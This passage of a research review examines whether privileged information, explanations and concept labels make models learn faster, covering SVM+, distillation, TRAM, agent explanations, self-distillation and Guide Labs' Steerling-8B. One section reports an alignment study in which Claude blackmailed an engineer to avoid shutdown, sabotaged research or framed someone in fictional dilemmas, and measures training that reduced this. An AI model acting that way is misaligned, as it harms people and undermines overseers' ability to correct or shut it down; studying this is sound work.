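| Privileged information | Ordinary model | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the training answers contain noise) | 88 | 95 | 96 |
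| Inputs without noise | 68 | 70 | 90 |
| The three inputs that matter, the same for every example | 89 | 97 | 98 |
| The three inputs that matter, different for each example | 55 | 56 | 96 |

In the second and fourth simulations, the teacher was far more accurate than the ordinary model, but the student barely improved. In the second, the noise in the inputs is unrelated to the privileged information, so the teacher can't pass on anything that helps with a new noisy input. In the fourth, the student is a linear model and can't identify which three inputs matter for a given example. The third simulation is the closest to concept labels, because the teacher in effect indicates which parts of the input the student should use.

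In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher received images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student received the same images at 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, distillation improved the student's accuracy, and the benefit shrank as the number of images grew. In another test, the student classified noisy colour photographs. Distillation from 300 labelled photographs didn't help, but accuracy rose when the teacher also supplied answers for the rest of the 50,000 training photographs, which had privileged information but no labels.

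*Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout* (Lambert, Sener and Savarese, 2018) uses privileged information to control dropout in a deep network. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly disturbs a network's internal values during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In this version, the values are multiplied by random numbers with an average of 1, and the privileged information controls how much those numbers vary. After training, the network runs without this noise, so it doesn't need the privileged information.

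Lambert and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 categories of photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. The privileged information was a copy of each photograph with everything outside the bounding box blacked out. With 75,000 training images, privileged information raised accuracy from 37.9% to 42.3%. With 200,000 images, accuracy was slightly lower with privileged information than without it (55.5% against 56.0%), and with 600,000 there was no difference. They conclude that privileged information reduces the amount of training data needed but doesn't raise the accuracy a model can eventually reach.

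This experiment had better controls than most. When the amount of noise was random, accuracy was more than 3.8 points lower than with the privileged information, so extra randomness explains little of the 4.4-point gain. Multitask networks that also predicted the box or its outline reached 40.0% and 40.5%. Another published design, which forces parts of the network to use only the object's region, reached 41.4% with 75,000 images, but this early gain became a loss with 200,000, when the design fell 5.3 points behind the ordinary network. Lambert and colleagues attribute the loss to bias from the design's rigid structure.

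Privileged information for only 4% of the images, or 3,000 boxes, gave nearly the full benefit. The method therefore needs few annotations, but it is harder to explain the gain by what the network learned from each box.

### Reproducing SVM+ with example weights

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, proved that example weights can reproduce any SVM+ solution. In a support vector machine, each training example has a limit on how much it can influence the boundary. SVM+ uses the privileged features to raise some of these limits and lower others, and a weighted machine can use the final limits as its weights. They confirmed this by training both machines to tell handwritten fives from eights, with the poetic descriptions as privileged information. The two classifiers were identical once the weighted machine used SVM+'s offset.

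This means everything the poems contributed fits into one number per image. It doesn't make the privileged information redundant, because the copied weights came from SVM+.

The proof by Lapin and colleagues also shows that the weights equivalent to SVM+ never favour easy examples on average, so SVM+ can't reach some solutions in which the examples with the largest errors count for less. This conflicts with a common account, given by Sharmanska and colleagues, that SVM+ concentrates on easy examples.

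Good weights for training examples can also come from other sources. On a spam-detection dataset, Lapin and colleagues trained a weighted support vector machine on a third of the data and used the other two-thirds to learn the weights. It did about as well as an ordinary support vector machine trained on two-thirds of the data. In another test, three people rated how clearly each of 100 digits was a five or an eight, giving 16 ratings per digit. Weights based on these ratings helped when there were few training digits, but the benefit shrank as the number grew.

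A more direct check is to use random features as the privileged information. In *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) ask whether privileged information is what helps. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reports that SVM+ with randomly generated features gave the same results as an ordinary support vector machine. A sound method should behave this way when its extra information is worthless, so the result counts against privileged information only where the real features do no better than the random ones.

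### Longer training and empty inputs

Provodin and colleagues reran several of the best-known experiments. They first repeated two of the distillation simulations with more data. The figures show the share of correct answers.

| Training examples | True distance known: ordinary | True distance known: distilled | Relevant inputs known: ordinary | Relevant inputs known: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
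| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | not tested | not tested | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Provodin and colleagues object that the gain quickly fades and that both teachers have almost perfect information about the boundary, which is unlikely in practice.

Provodin and colleagues' other reruns are more damaging because they leave little or no gain to explain. The original handwritten-digit test stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues let all the models continue, the ordinary model caught up, even with only 300 or 500 images. Distillation hadn't saved computation either, since the student's 50 passes came after 50 passes by the teacher.

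In another of the original experiments, the student learned to predict the forces in a robot arm's joints, and it did better at higher values of a setting called the temperature. In the code, raising the temperature divided the teacher's predictions by a larger number, which pushed them towards zero. Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always gave zero and got the best student. The improvement therefore came from pulling the student's predictions towards zero, not from the teacher's knowledge.

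They also examined TRAM, the method of Collier and colleagues for handling unreliable annotators. TRAM has two output parts, or heads, on top of shared layers that read the input. The first head also receives the privileged information, and its errors train the shared layers. The second head then learns to predict the answer from those layers without privileged information, and the model uses only this head after training. The first head is meant to account for odd labels from a careless annotator, so that the shared layers don't have to adapt to them.

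Collier and colleagues tested TRAM on a simulated wave-shaped curve, where 30% of the labels were random and the privileged information showed which ones. With 2,500 examples, TRAM fitted the data much better than an ordinary network. Provodin and colleagues then replaced the privileged information with zeros, and TRAM did just as well. When trained for 200 passes through the data, the ordinary network also matched TRAM at every dataset size they tried. TRAM did learn in fewer passes, but because of its structure rather than the information about the annotators.

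Neither network recovered the original curve. The random labels average zero, so both learned a wave about 70% as high as the true one. Provodin and colleagues take this as evidence that TRAM doesn't "explain away" the noise. This objection is weaker than the one from the test with zeros because it depends partly on what "explain away" means. Collier and colleagues had claimed a good fit to the average label, noise included.

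### Four datasets with no gain

Provodin and colleagues also tested both methods on four real datasets. In the first two rows, scores run from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (a perfect ranking of cases). In the other two, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Privileged information | Ordinary | TRAM | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy an item? | Clicks and items added to the cart | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
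| Does a person have heart disease? | Age, income and similar facts | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Is an asteroid hazardous? | Some of the recorded properties | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Does a person smoke or drink? | Some of the medical measurements | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The privileged information was useful in every case, since the teacher always scored higher than the ordinary model. But the students did no better than the ordinary model, and TRAM did clearly worse on the last task. Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid theoretical or empirical evidence that learning from privileged information works in realistic settings, though they add that their results don't rule it out.

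### How far the criticism reaches

The shrinking gain in the simulations is weak evidence against privileged information, because a method that reduces the number of examples a model needs should help less as the training set grows. In both simulations, the distilled model did as well with 200 examples as the ordinary model did with 2,000. A tenfold reduction would matter a great deal in medicine, where each example may be a patient.

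Provodin and colleagues trained on 70% of each real dataset, or roughly 63,000 asteroid records, 180,000 heart-disease records and 630,000 records of smokers and drinkers. With so many examples and a modest number of input columns, the models may have had little left to gain. Training on a few hundred records from the same sources would have tested the claim about scarce data.

The type of privileged information also matters. A shopper's clicks come after the prediction and may depend on things that the model's inputs don't reveal, such as the shopper's mood. Provodin and colleagues show mathematically that distillation slightly increases a linear model's error in the extreme case where the privileged features are unrelated to the inputs. Their formula gives an increase of about 4% with 200 examples, 50 inputs, ten privileged features, and equal contributions from the privileged features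 and from noise. Knee findings are at the other extreme, because radiologists read them from the same X-ray that the model receives.

Distillation and TRAM use privileged information as an input to part of the system during training, whereas bottleneck and multitask models have to predict it. Provodin and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that predict it, so their experiments don't test the most common ways of using concept labels.

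These replies don't account for every result. The digit experiment used only a few hundred images, and the gain still disappeared with longer training. Neither the amount of data nor the type of information explains TRAM's success with zeros. A concept-label study could contain the same mistakes, even if there is a plausible reason why concepts should help.

### When the answers are unreliable

*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) examines when methods like TRAM work. The experiments used image datasets with real information about the annotation process and a new large benchmark, ImageNet-PI. Privileged information helped most when it let the network easily tell correct labels from wrong ones and gave it a shortcut for memorising the wrong ones. For example, if a network can learn that one annotator always answers "cat",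 it can fit that person's mistakes without changing how it recognises cats.

When the privileged information was too good at predicting the answer, these methods often did worse than ordinary training. Concept labels could have this problem, since people choose concepts because they predict the answer. If a TRAM-style network received the ten knee findings as an input, its first head could predict the grade from them, and the shared layers might learn little from the X-ray. Concept labels are therefore probably better used as prediction targets than as extra inputs during training.

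### Work from 2026

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that earlier studies often mixed together. The potential of privileged information is how much better a model could do if it always had the information. Its realisation is how much of that advantage remains when the information is no longer available. In the shopping experiment, the potential was about ten points and the realised gain was zero.

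Bokov and colleagues estimate the potential gain from privileged information using only the training data. They compare how well typical models fit the data with and without the privileged information, allowing for the added complexity of using it. In tests on two kinds of statistical model, this measure closely tracked the actual gain as the quality of the information varied. A developer could use such a measure to reject a poor set of concept labels early, but a high value wouldn't guarantee a gain. Bokov and colleagues say the field still lacks a general explanation of how and when privileged information transfers useful knowledge.

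*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) is more positive, claiming that privileged information makes learning both faster and better. Its models make predictions about tables of data after reading some labelled rows. During training, the model also receives a summary of the process that generated the data. Training gradually replaces this summary with the model's own prediction of it, so the model learns to work without the true one. This avoids an abrupt loss of information at the end of training, but a description of a data-generating process is not a set of human concepts. The design also adds a small network and extra inputs, so a version with the extra inputs held constant would be an important comparison.

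Other recent results are mixed. *PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, cites findings that stronger privileged features don't necessarily produce better students and that teachers with privileged information can bias a student's solutions or produce unstable gains.

### Controls for a concept-label study

The failures above suggest five controls for any study that credits concept labels with faster learning:

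- **Shuffled labels.** Researchers give each X-ray the ten findings of another X-ray chosen at random. This keeps the findings as common as before but breaks their connection to the image. If the gain survives, it comes from the design of the model or from a general effect of extra training targets. A second version shuffles findings only among X-rays with the same grade, so that they still reveal the grade. The gain that this version loses must come from details of individual knees.
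- **Random labels of equal size.** Each bird species gets a made-up list of 112 yes-or-no values instead of its real attributes. The lists would almost certainly still identify every species, but they would have no visual meaning. If they work as well as the real attributes, human concepts are not the cause of the gain.
- **Matched training length.** Every model trains until its error on held-out data stops falling, and the total for a distilled model includes the training of its teacher. Researchers should also report the error at each stage, because reaching the same accuracy in fewer steps is a real saving if the steps cost no more.
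- **Matched annotation budget.** Since each X-ray with findings takes 11 judgements, the comparison model should get the benefit of the same effort, either as more graded X-rays or as 11 independent grades per X-ray. If radiologists' errors are independent, averaging 11 grades cuts the random error to less than a third.
- **A full learning curve.** Researchers compare the models at many dataset sizes, with separate tuning and several training runs at each size. They can then read off how many examples each model needs to reach a given error. For medical images, each smaller dataset should contain fewer patients and not just fewer images per patient.

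The first two controls need care with a strict bottleneck. A bottleneck with shuffled findings has almost nothing to base its grade on, so it will fail whatever the reason for the original gain. A fairer comparison is a network with the same narrow layer, trained only on the grade. Another replaces the findings with ten measurements computed from the image that predict the grade about as well but mean nothing to a radiologist. If a bottleneck built on those measurements learns just as quickly, human concepts aren't the source of the advantage.

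## Experiments with explanations and privileged hints in agents and language models

Supervision can also come as sentences instead of a fixed list of labels. A sentence can name whichever concept matters in a particular example and explain why an answer is right or wrong. If training on such sentences helps, the benefit could come from the human concepts in them, from task information that any good hint would supply, or from having more training signal per example. Many experiments control for the amount of signal, but very few compare human concepts with other hints that carry the same information.

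### Agents that predict explanations

*Tell me why!* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. That object was unique in one respect, such as being the only green one. The objects came in matching pairs in every other respect, so the agent had to compare all four.

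Some agents also had to predict sentences. When an agent stood next to an object, the target sentence described it, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. After the agent made a choice, the target sentence gave the reason the choice was right or wrong. This is a form of multitask training, so the agent didn't need any sentences once it was trained.

| Task | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
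|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat grid | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Finding the relevant property by experiment, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Finding the relevant property by experiment, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing among four objects would be right 25% of the time. In the last two tasks, only one property earned rewards in each episode. The agent had to discover which one by changing an object's colour, shape or texture and then checking whether its choice earned a reward. During training, the explanations for these tasks named that property, which the agent would later have to find for itself.

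On the flat grid, agents without explanations learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, the easiest properties to detect, but never properly learned to use shape or texture. When only position and colour could matter, they learned as quickly as agents with explanations. Lampinen and colleagues note that reward alone is enough to learn the tasks in principle, so the explanations mainly helped training get past an easy partial solution.

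Explanations also influenced which rule an agent learned when several rules fitted the training data. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had predicted explanations about shape alone chose the object with the unique shape 87.5% of the time, and those that had predicted explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture 86.2% of the time. Agents without explanations favoured colour. As with the birds' backgrounds, more training examples of the same kind would not have helped agents tell which rule was intended.

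Several controls rule out extra training signal as the cause. Sentences chosen at random from other situations gave no benefit. Sentences that fitted the room but not the agent's actions slowed learning on the basic task and prevented it on the experimentation tasks. Reconstructing the whole image, which provides far more information at every step, was not enough either. Agents that received the explanations as input but did not predict them did no better than agents without explanations.

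The controls do not show that the concepts had to be human. The agents began with no knowledge of language, and a program produced the sentences from templates. To the agents, "red" was an arbitrary code for something that affected the reward, and a made-up word would have worked just as well. The researchers had also built the tasks from the same properties the sentences named, so ontology bias could not arise. Lampinen and colleagues warn that some subjects may be too complex for simple explanations, and that forcing a system to follow simple explanations of those subjects could do harm.

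### Human and machine-made descriptions

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) compared human descriptions with several alternatives in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They first collected patterns that people find natural. Participants saw a four-by-four board of red and white squares with one square covered, and guessed the covered square's colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. Each guess became part of the board that the next participant saw. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the resulting patterns and used it to generate a second set of boards with similar statistics.

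An agent then played a game on these boards, uncovering red squares while trying to avoid white ones. All the agents trained only on the human-made boards, but the ordinary agent did better on the machine-made boards, whereas people did better on the human-made ones. Kumar and colleagues trained other agents that also had to predict some representation of the hidden board.

| What the agent also predicted | Boards on which it did better |
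|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| People's descriptions | Human-made |
| A template listing the position of every red square | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Programs that draw the board, using a library of learned shapes | Human-made |
| Programs that draw the board, without a library | No significant difference |

The agent with people's descriptions scored highest on human-made boards but did worse than the ordinary agent on machine-made boards. The amount of information cannot explain this, because the list of positions and the board itself both specify every square.

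The programs complicate the case for human concepts. An algorithm wrote them, and in one version also built a library of shapes that recurred across boards, such as a U. Agents that predicted these programs became more human-like too, although no person had named the shapes. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs with the library. The benefit therefore seems to come from abstractions that suit the patterns. Human language supplies them, but an algorithm that searches for compact descriptions can find some of them as well.

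This experiment comes closest to separating human concepts from other informative hints, but the pretrained language model that converted each description into 768 numbers may have represented ordinary prose better than lists of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues also compared the agents only after a million episodes, so the results don't show how many episodes the descriptions saved. Relying on human patterns lowered the agents' scores on machine-made boards, but the agents never trained on those boards, so the lower scores aren't evidence of a permanent limit on their performance.

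### Rationales written by a larger model

Human explanations are expensive, so researchers soon began using explanations written by language models instead. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, write a short rationale for each answer. They then trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, to produce either the answer or the rationale, depending on a prefix added to the input. Training minimised the error on the answer plus a weighted error on the rationale. In use, T5 produced only the answer.

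| Dataset | Share of examples needed to beat ordinary training on all of them | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PaLM rationales | Accuracy, rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 12.5% | 88.4% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| ANLI (a harder version of the same task) | 25% | 43.6% | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| CQA (common-sense questions) | 75% | 62.2% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
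| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 80% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 63.0% |

The eightfold saving on e-SNLI corresponds to a difference of only about one percentage point on the full dataset, so, like the 25% figure for the knee X-rays, it may overstate the benefit. The six-point gain on ANLI is more impressive.

Rationales helped less when T5 had to write them before the answer. Accuracy was 43.5% on ANLI and 61.4% on CQA, both slightly below ordinary training. Similarly, in the bird experiments, concept labels helped multitask training but a strict bottleneck lowered accuracy.

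Hsieh and colleagues did not test scrambled rationales, so their results can't show whether the rationales helped through their content or only as extra signal. The rationales also came from a much larger model and may have passed on knowledge that T5 lacked. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) reports the scrambled-rationale control for three other small models. When the rationale came after the answer, shuffling its words reduced average accuracy only from 73.2% to 72.0%. When it came before the answer, shuffling reduced average accuracy from 69.9% to 32.7%, because the model had to produce an answer after a string of jumbled words.

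A coherent argument therefore adds little when the rationale follows the answer. But the shuffled words still name relevant things. One rationale about throwing a baseball still contains words such as "strength" and "bodybuilders" after shuffling, so it is rather like a set of concept labels. Replacing those words with words from an unrelated rationale would test whether their content matters.

### Distilling privileged information into an agent

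Developers now use privileged hints to train language-model agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Reinforcement learning is difficult here because a model that never completes a task gets no reward to learn from. A stronger model's successful attempts could help, but companies often hide that model's chain of thought and show only its actions.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, turn those actions into hints. Their method, π-Distill, has four steps:

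1. A strong model, in this case DeepSeek V3.1, attempts the training tasks. For each task it solves, the researchers select the successful attempt with the fewest steps.
2. They convert the attempt into a hint. The hint contains either the full tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a summary written by the model in training.
3. One model acts as both teacher and student. The student sees the task and everything that has happened so far, and the teacher sees the same text plus the hint.
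4. The teacher attempts the task and receives a reward. Training then adjusts the model's behaviour both with and without the hint.

The objective to maximise is

J = αJ_teacher + (1 − α)J_student,

where

J_teacher = E[R] − β·KL(teacher‖student),

J_student = E[wR] − β·KL(teacher‖student).

R is the reward, and E is the average over the teacher's attempts. The KL divergence measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the student's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The weight w is the probability that the student would produce the attempt divided by the probability that the teacher would.

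The objective J_teacher trains the model to use the hint while staying close to what it might do without one. J_student makes successful actions more likely without the hint, and α controls the balance between the two objectives. Even with α = 1, when only the teacher is trained directly, the student can improve because the teacher and student share all their parameters.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Travel Planner tests whether an agent can plan trips, and τ-Bench tests whether it can handle customer service. No model trained on the airline tasks.

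| Training method | Travel Planner | τ-Bench, retail | τ-Bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Imitating DeepSeek's actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Imitating its actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| π-Distill, best α for each task | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

π-Distill gained 16.6 points over reinforcement learning alone on Travel Planner and 7.2 on the retail tasks. Part of this gain could come simply from DeepSeek's successful attempts, which ordinary reinforcement learning did not have. The fairer comparison is with the model that imitated DeepSeek's actions before reinforcement learning, and there the gains were 12.8 and 7.6 points. Choosing the best α flatters the method slightly, but all three values of α beat every other method in the table on these two tasks.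 The airline results varied too much between training runs to support a firm conclusion.

No type of hint was best in every experiment. When Penaloza and colleagues trained only the student's behaviour, hints that only slightly changed the teacher's behaviour tended to work well. Some hints made the teacher worse at first and became useful only after it had learned to use them. In other runs the teacher learned to ignore the hint, and the result was worse than reinforcement learning alone.

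The imitation baselines show that how a model uses privileged information matters, not just whether it has it. The study has no condition with irrelevant hints, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on the hints' content. It also has little bearing on human concepts, because a list of tool names, though readable, records what another model did and doesn't explain the task in human terms.

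### Models that teach themselves

Self-distillation usually needs no stronger model during training. The student attempts a problem without help. A copy of the student then receives privileged information, such as the correct solution or feedback on the attempt, and assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. An attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore provides 1,000 training signals, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might provide one reward.

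*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version called SDPO that can use feedback from the environment, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applied the same idea to written feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) makes explicit the assumption that the model succeeds more often with the extra information than without it. If it doesn't, the copy that sees the extra information has nothing useful to teach.

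The form of the information can matter a lot. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher copy of the model a critique that followed the student's own steps. This beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 16.1 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.3. A reference solution often takes a different route from the student's, so it pushes the student to change even its correct steps. The critique mainly affects the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong. Unlike reinforcement learning, both forms of self-distillation give a signal at every token, so the number of signals can't explain the 5.3-point difference between them.

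*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hints that resemble concept labels. A large language model read each mathematics problem and its solution, then wrote three short hints: a strategy, such as a theorem to use; a general way of framing the problem; and a category naming the area of mathematics and the type of object. The category hints averaged 18 tokens, compared with 657 for a full solution. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems, using the best checkpoint for each set.

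| Information given to the copy | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-distillation | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The two larger models did slightly better with the short hints than with full solutions. When Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison for framings and categories with three training runs each, the advantage averaged across all checkpoints was about 1.0 point for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.5 to 0.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model did no better with the short hints.

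With the two larger models, every kind of information raised the score by at least three points, and the best and worst kinds differed by less than two. Even giving the problem's category helped this much, although a category reveals very little about how to solve a particular problem, so much of the gain may come from something other than the hint. For example, the copy used the model's "thinking" mode and the student did not, so the student could have learned from that mode even without a hint. Self-distillation with no hint would test this explanation.

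Other researchers have designed controls of this kind. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) measures how much each type of solution helps compared with training without one, while keeping access to the final answer constant. It finds that training the student on different attempts could reverse whether the benefit carried over. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), the copy receives a worked example from a different problem, along with a warning not to treat it as a hint. Any gain that remains after this swap can't depend on information about the problem itself.

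Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical assessment in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*. They re-examined SDPO and a second leading method on programming, science, tool use and mathematics, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. The reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. The researchers attribute the gains largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had, and conclude that using privileged information effectively remains an open challenge.

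Privileged information can even make reasoning worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that performance in mathematics dropped by up to 40%. The student model is trained to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The copy expresses little doubt, so the student learns to do the same. This can speed up learning on a narrow range of problems, but the student no longer reconsiders its reasoning on unfamiliar ones.

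Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, varied the content and source of the privileged information. They compared worked solutions, feedback and rewordings of the question on three datasets. On logic problems, the best condition raised accuracy by 49.5 points from 42.4%, but accuracy with worked solutions varied by 42 points depending on which model wrote them and how the researchers selected them. On hard mathematics problems, eight of the nine conditions made no clear difference and the ninth lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Rewordings, which supply no answer, appeared to help on questions that require combining several facts but to hurt on logic problems. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences are unreliable.

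### Training on reasons for good behaviour

Explanations may be more useful for teaching a model how to behave in situations its training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had found that Claude sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

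| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas similar to the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

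The researchers added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules to Claude's prompt so that its responses would contain more ethical reasoning. They removed the instructions before training on the responses, so the instructions served as privileged information.

In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, so the data differed much more from the test. But training on it matched training on the larger set of test-like cases, with about 1/28 as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

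Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, had a similar effect. In another experiment, training on these documents together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

More training signal doesn't explain these results. The first two datasets of dilemmas were similar in size, and both contained only examples in which the AI behaved well. Comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per dataset gave similar results. Without the final step for the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

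It is harder to tell which part of the content mattered. Rewriting a response can improve the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the study did not test good advice paired with irrelevant reasons. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

The study also can't separate the effect of human concepts from that of other informative hints, because the behaviour it measures is defined by human ethics. Human concepts are therefore less likely to leave out something essential about this behaviour than about an X-ray, which makes the setting unusually favourable to concept supervision. The study found a large reduction in training text for one kind of behaviour, but the 3 million tokens don't include the computation Claude used to draft, review and rewrite the examples.

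## Language models pretrained with concept labels

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The main test of concept labels at this stage is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report from June, compares smaller models trained with and without concept labels. It finds no speed-up, and the models with labels did somewhat worse for the same compute.

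Guide Labs ran all the Steerling tests described here and has a stake in the results. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), its chief executive describes the company's purpose as engineering models that are auditable, steerable and understandable from the ground up. The company would have had good reason to advertise faster learning, so its report of a penalty is fairly credible, but its description of that penalty as small needs more scrutiny.

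### How Atlas labels the training text

Guide Labs built an automatic system, Atlas, to choose the concepts and write the labels. It works in three stages:

1. Atlas takes a sample of 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and code, and cuts them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, gives each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for things like topic, purpose and tone.
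2. Atlas sorts the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discards about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral-Small names the rest, and merging near-duplicates leaves over 33,000 concepts, such as "Fire behavior and resistance" and "Careers in sales and support".
3. A smaller model with 600 million parameters learns from 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to assign these concepts. It then labels the whole pretraining collection, which has about 11 billion chunks.

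People therefore neither chose the concepts nor wrote the labels, and the concepts are human only in that people can recognise them. To check whether people can, Guide Labs showed annotators the words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. They also rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators.

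The labels on individual chunks are less reliable than the names. Mistral-Small, the AI model that had also written the tags and names, rated the relevance of the final labels on chunks held back from training. The average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. In Steerling's training, a concept without a label counts as absent, so the model receives a wrong label whenever the annotator misses a concept.

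### A layer that splits the hidden state

For each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. An output layer then turns the hidden state into a score for every possible token. Guide Labs inserts a concept layer between the two, which splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, represents the named concepts. Each concept has its own learned vector, which the layer multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, does the same for about 101,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The layer is a bottleneck with two side channels, the discovered concepts and the residual.

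Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures errors in predicting tokens. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next token.
- The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the model combines a concept's activations at all positions into the probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is the activation at position t. An activation of 1% at each of 150 positions gives a probability of 78%.
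- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correct named concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts.

The last two losses adjust only the part of the layer that predicts discovered concepts. The labels therefore influence the rest of the network mainly through the concept loss, which works like multitask training.

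The labels also influence the model when training feeds them directly into the layer. At first, the layer always uses the true labels in place of its own predictions, which are unreliable early on and could encourage leakage. In Steerling's pretraining, the probability of using the true labels fell from 100% to 50% by the halfway point and stayed there. A shorter final stage, which Guide Labs calls mid-training, reduced it to zero, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use.

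In a trial with 1.5 billion parameters, Guide Labs compared this schedule with one that phased out true labels during pretraining. Language-modelling loss and benchmark results were about the same, so the additional true labels didn't make the model learn faster. The concept vectors did match their names much better when true labels continued (about 3.7 out of 5, against 2.6). Both versions trained on the concept loss, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without labels.

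### What the named concepts leave out

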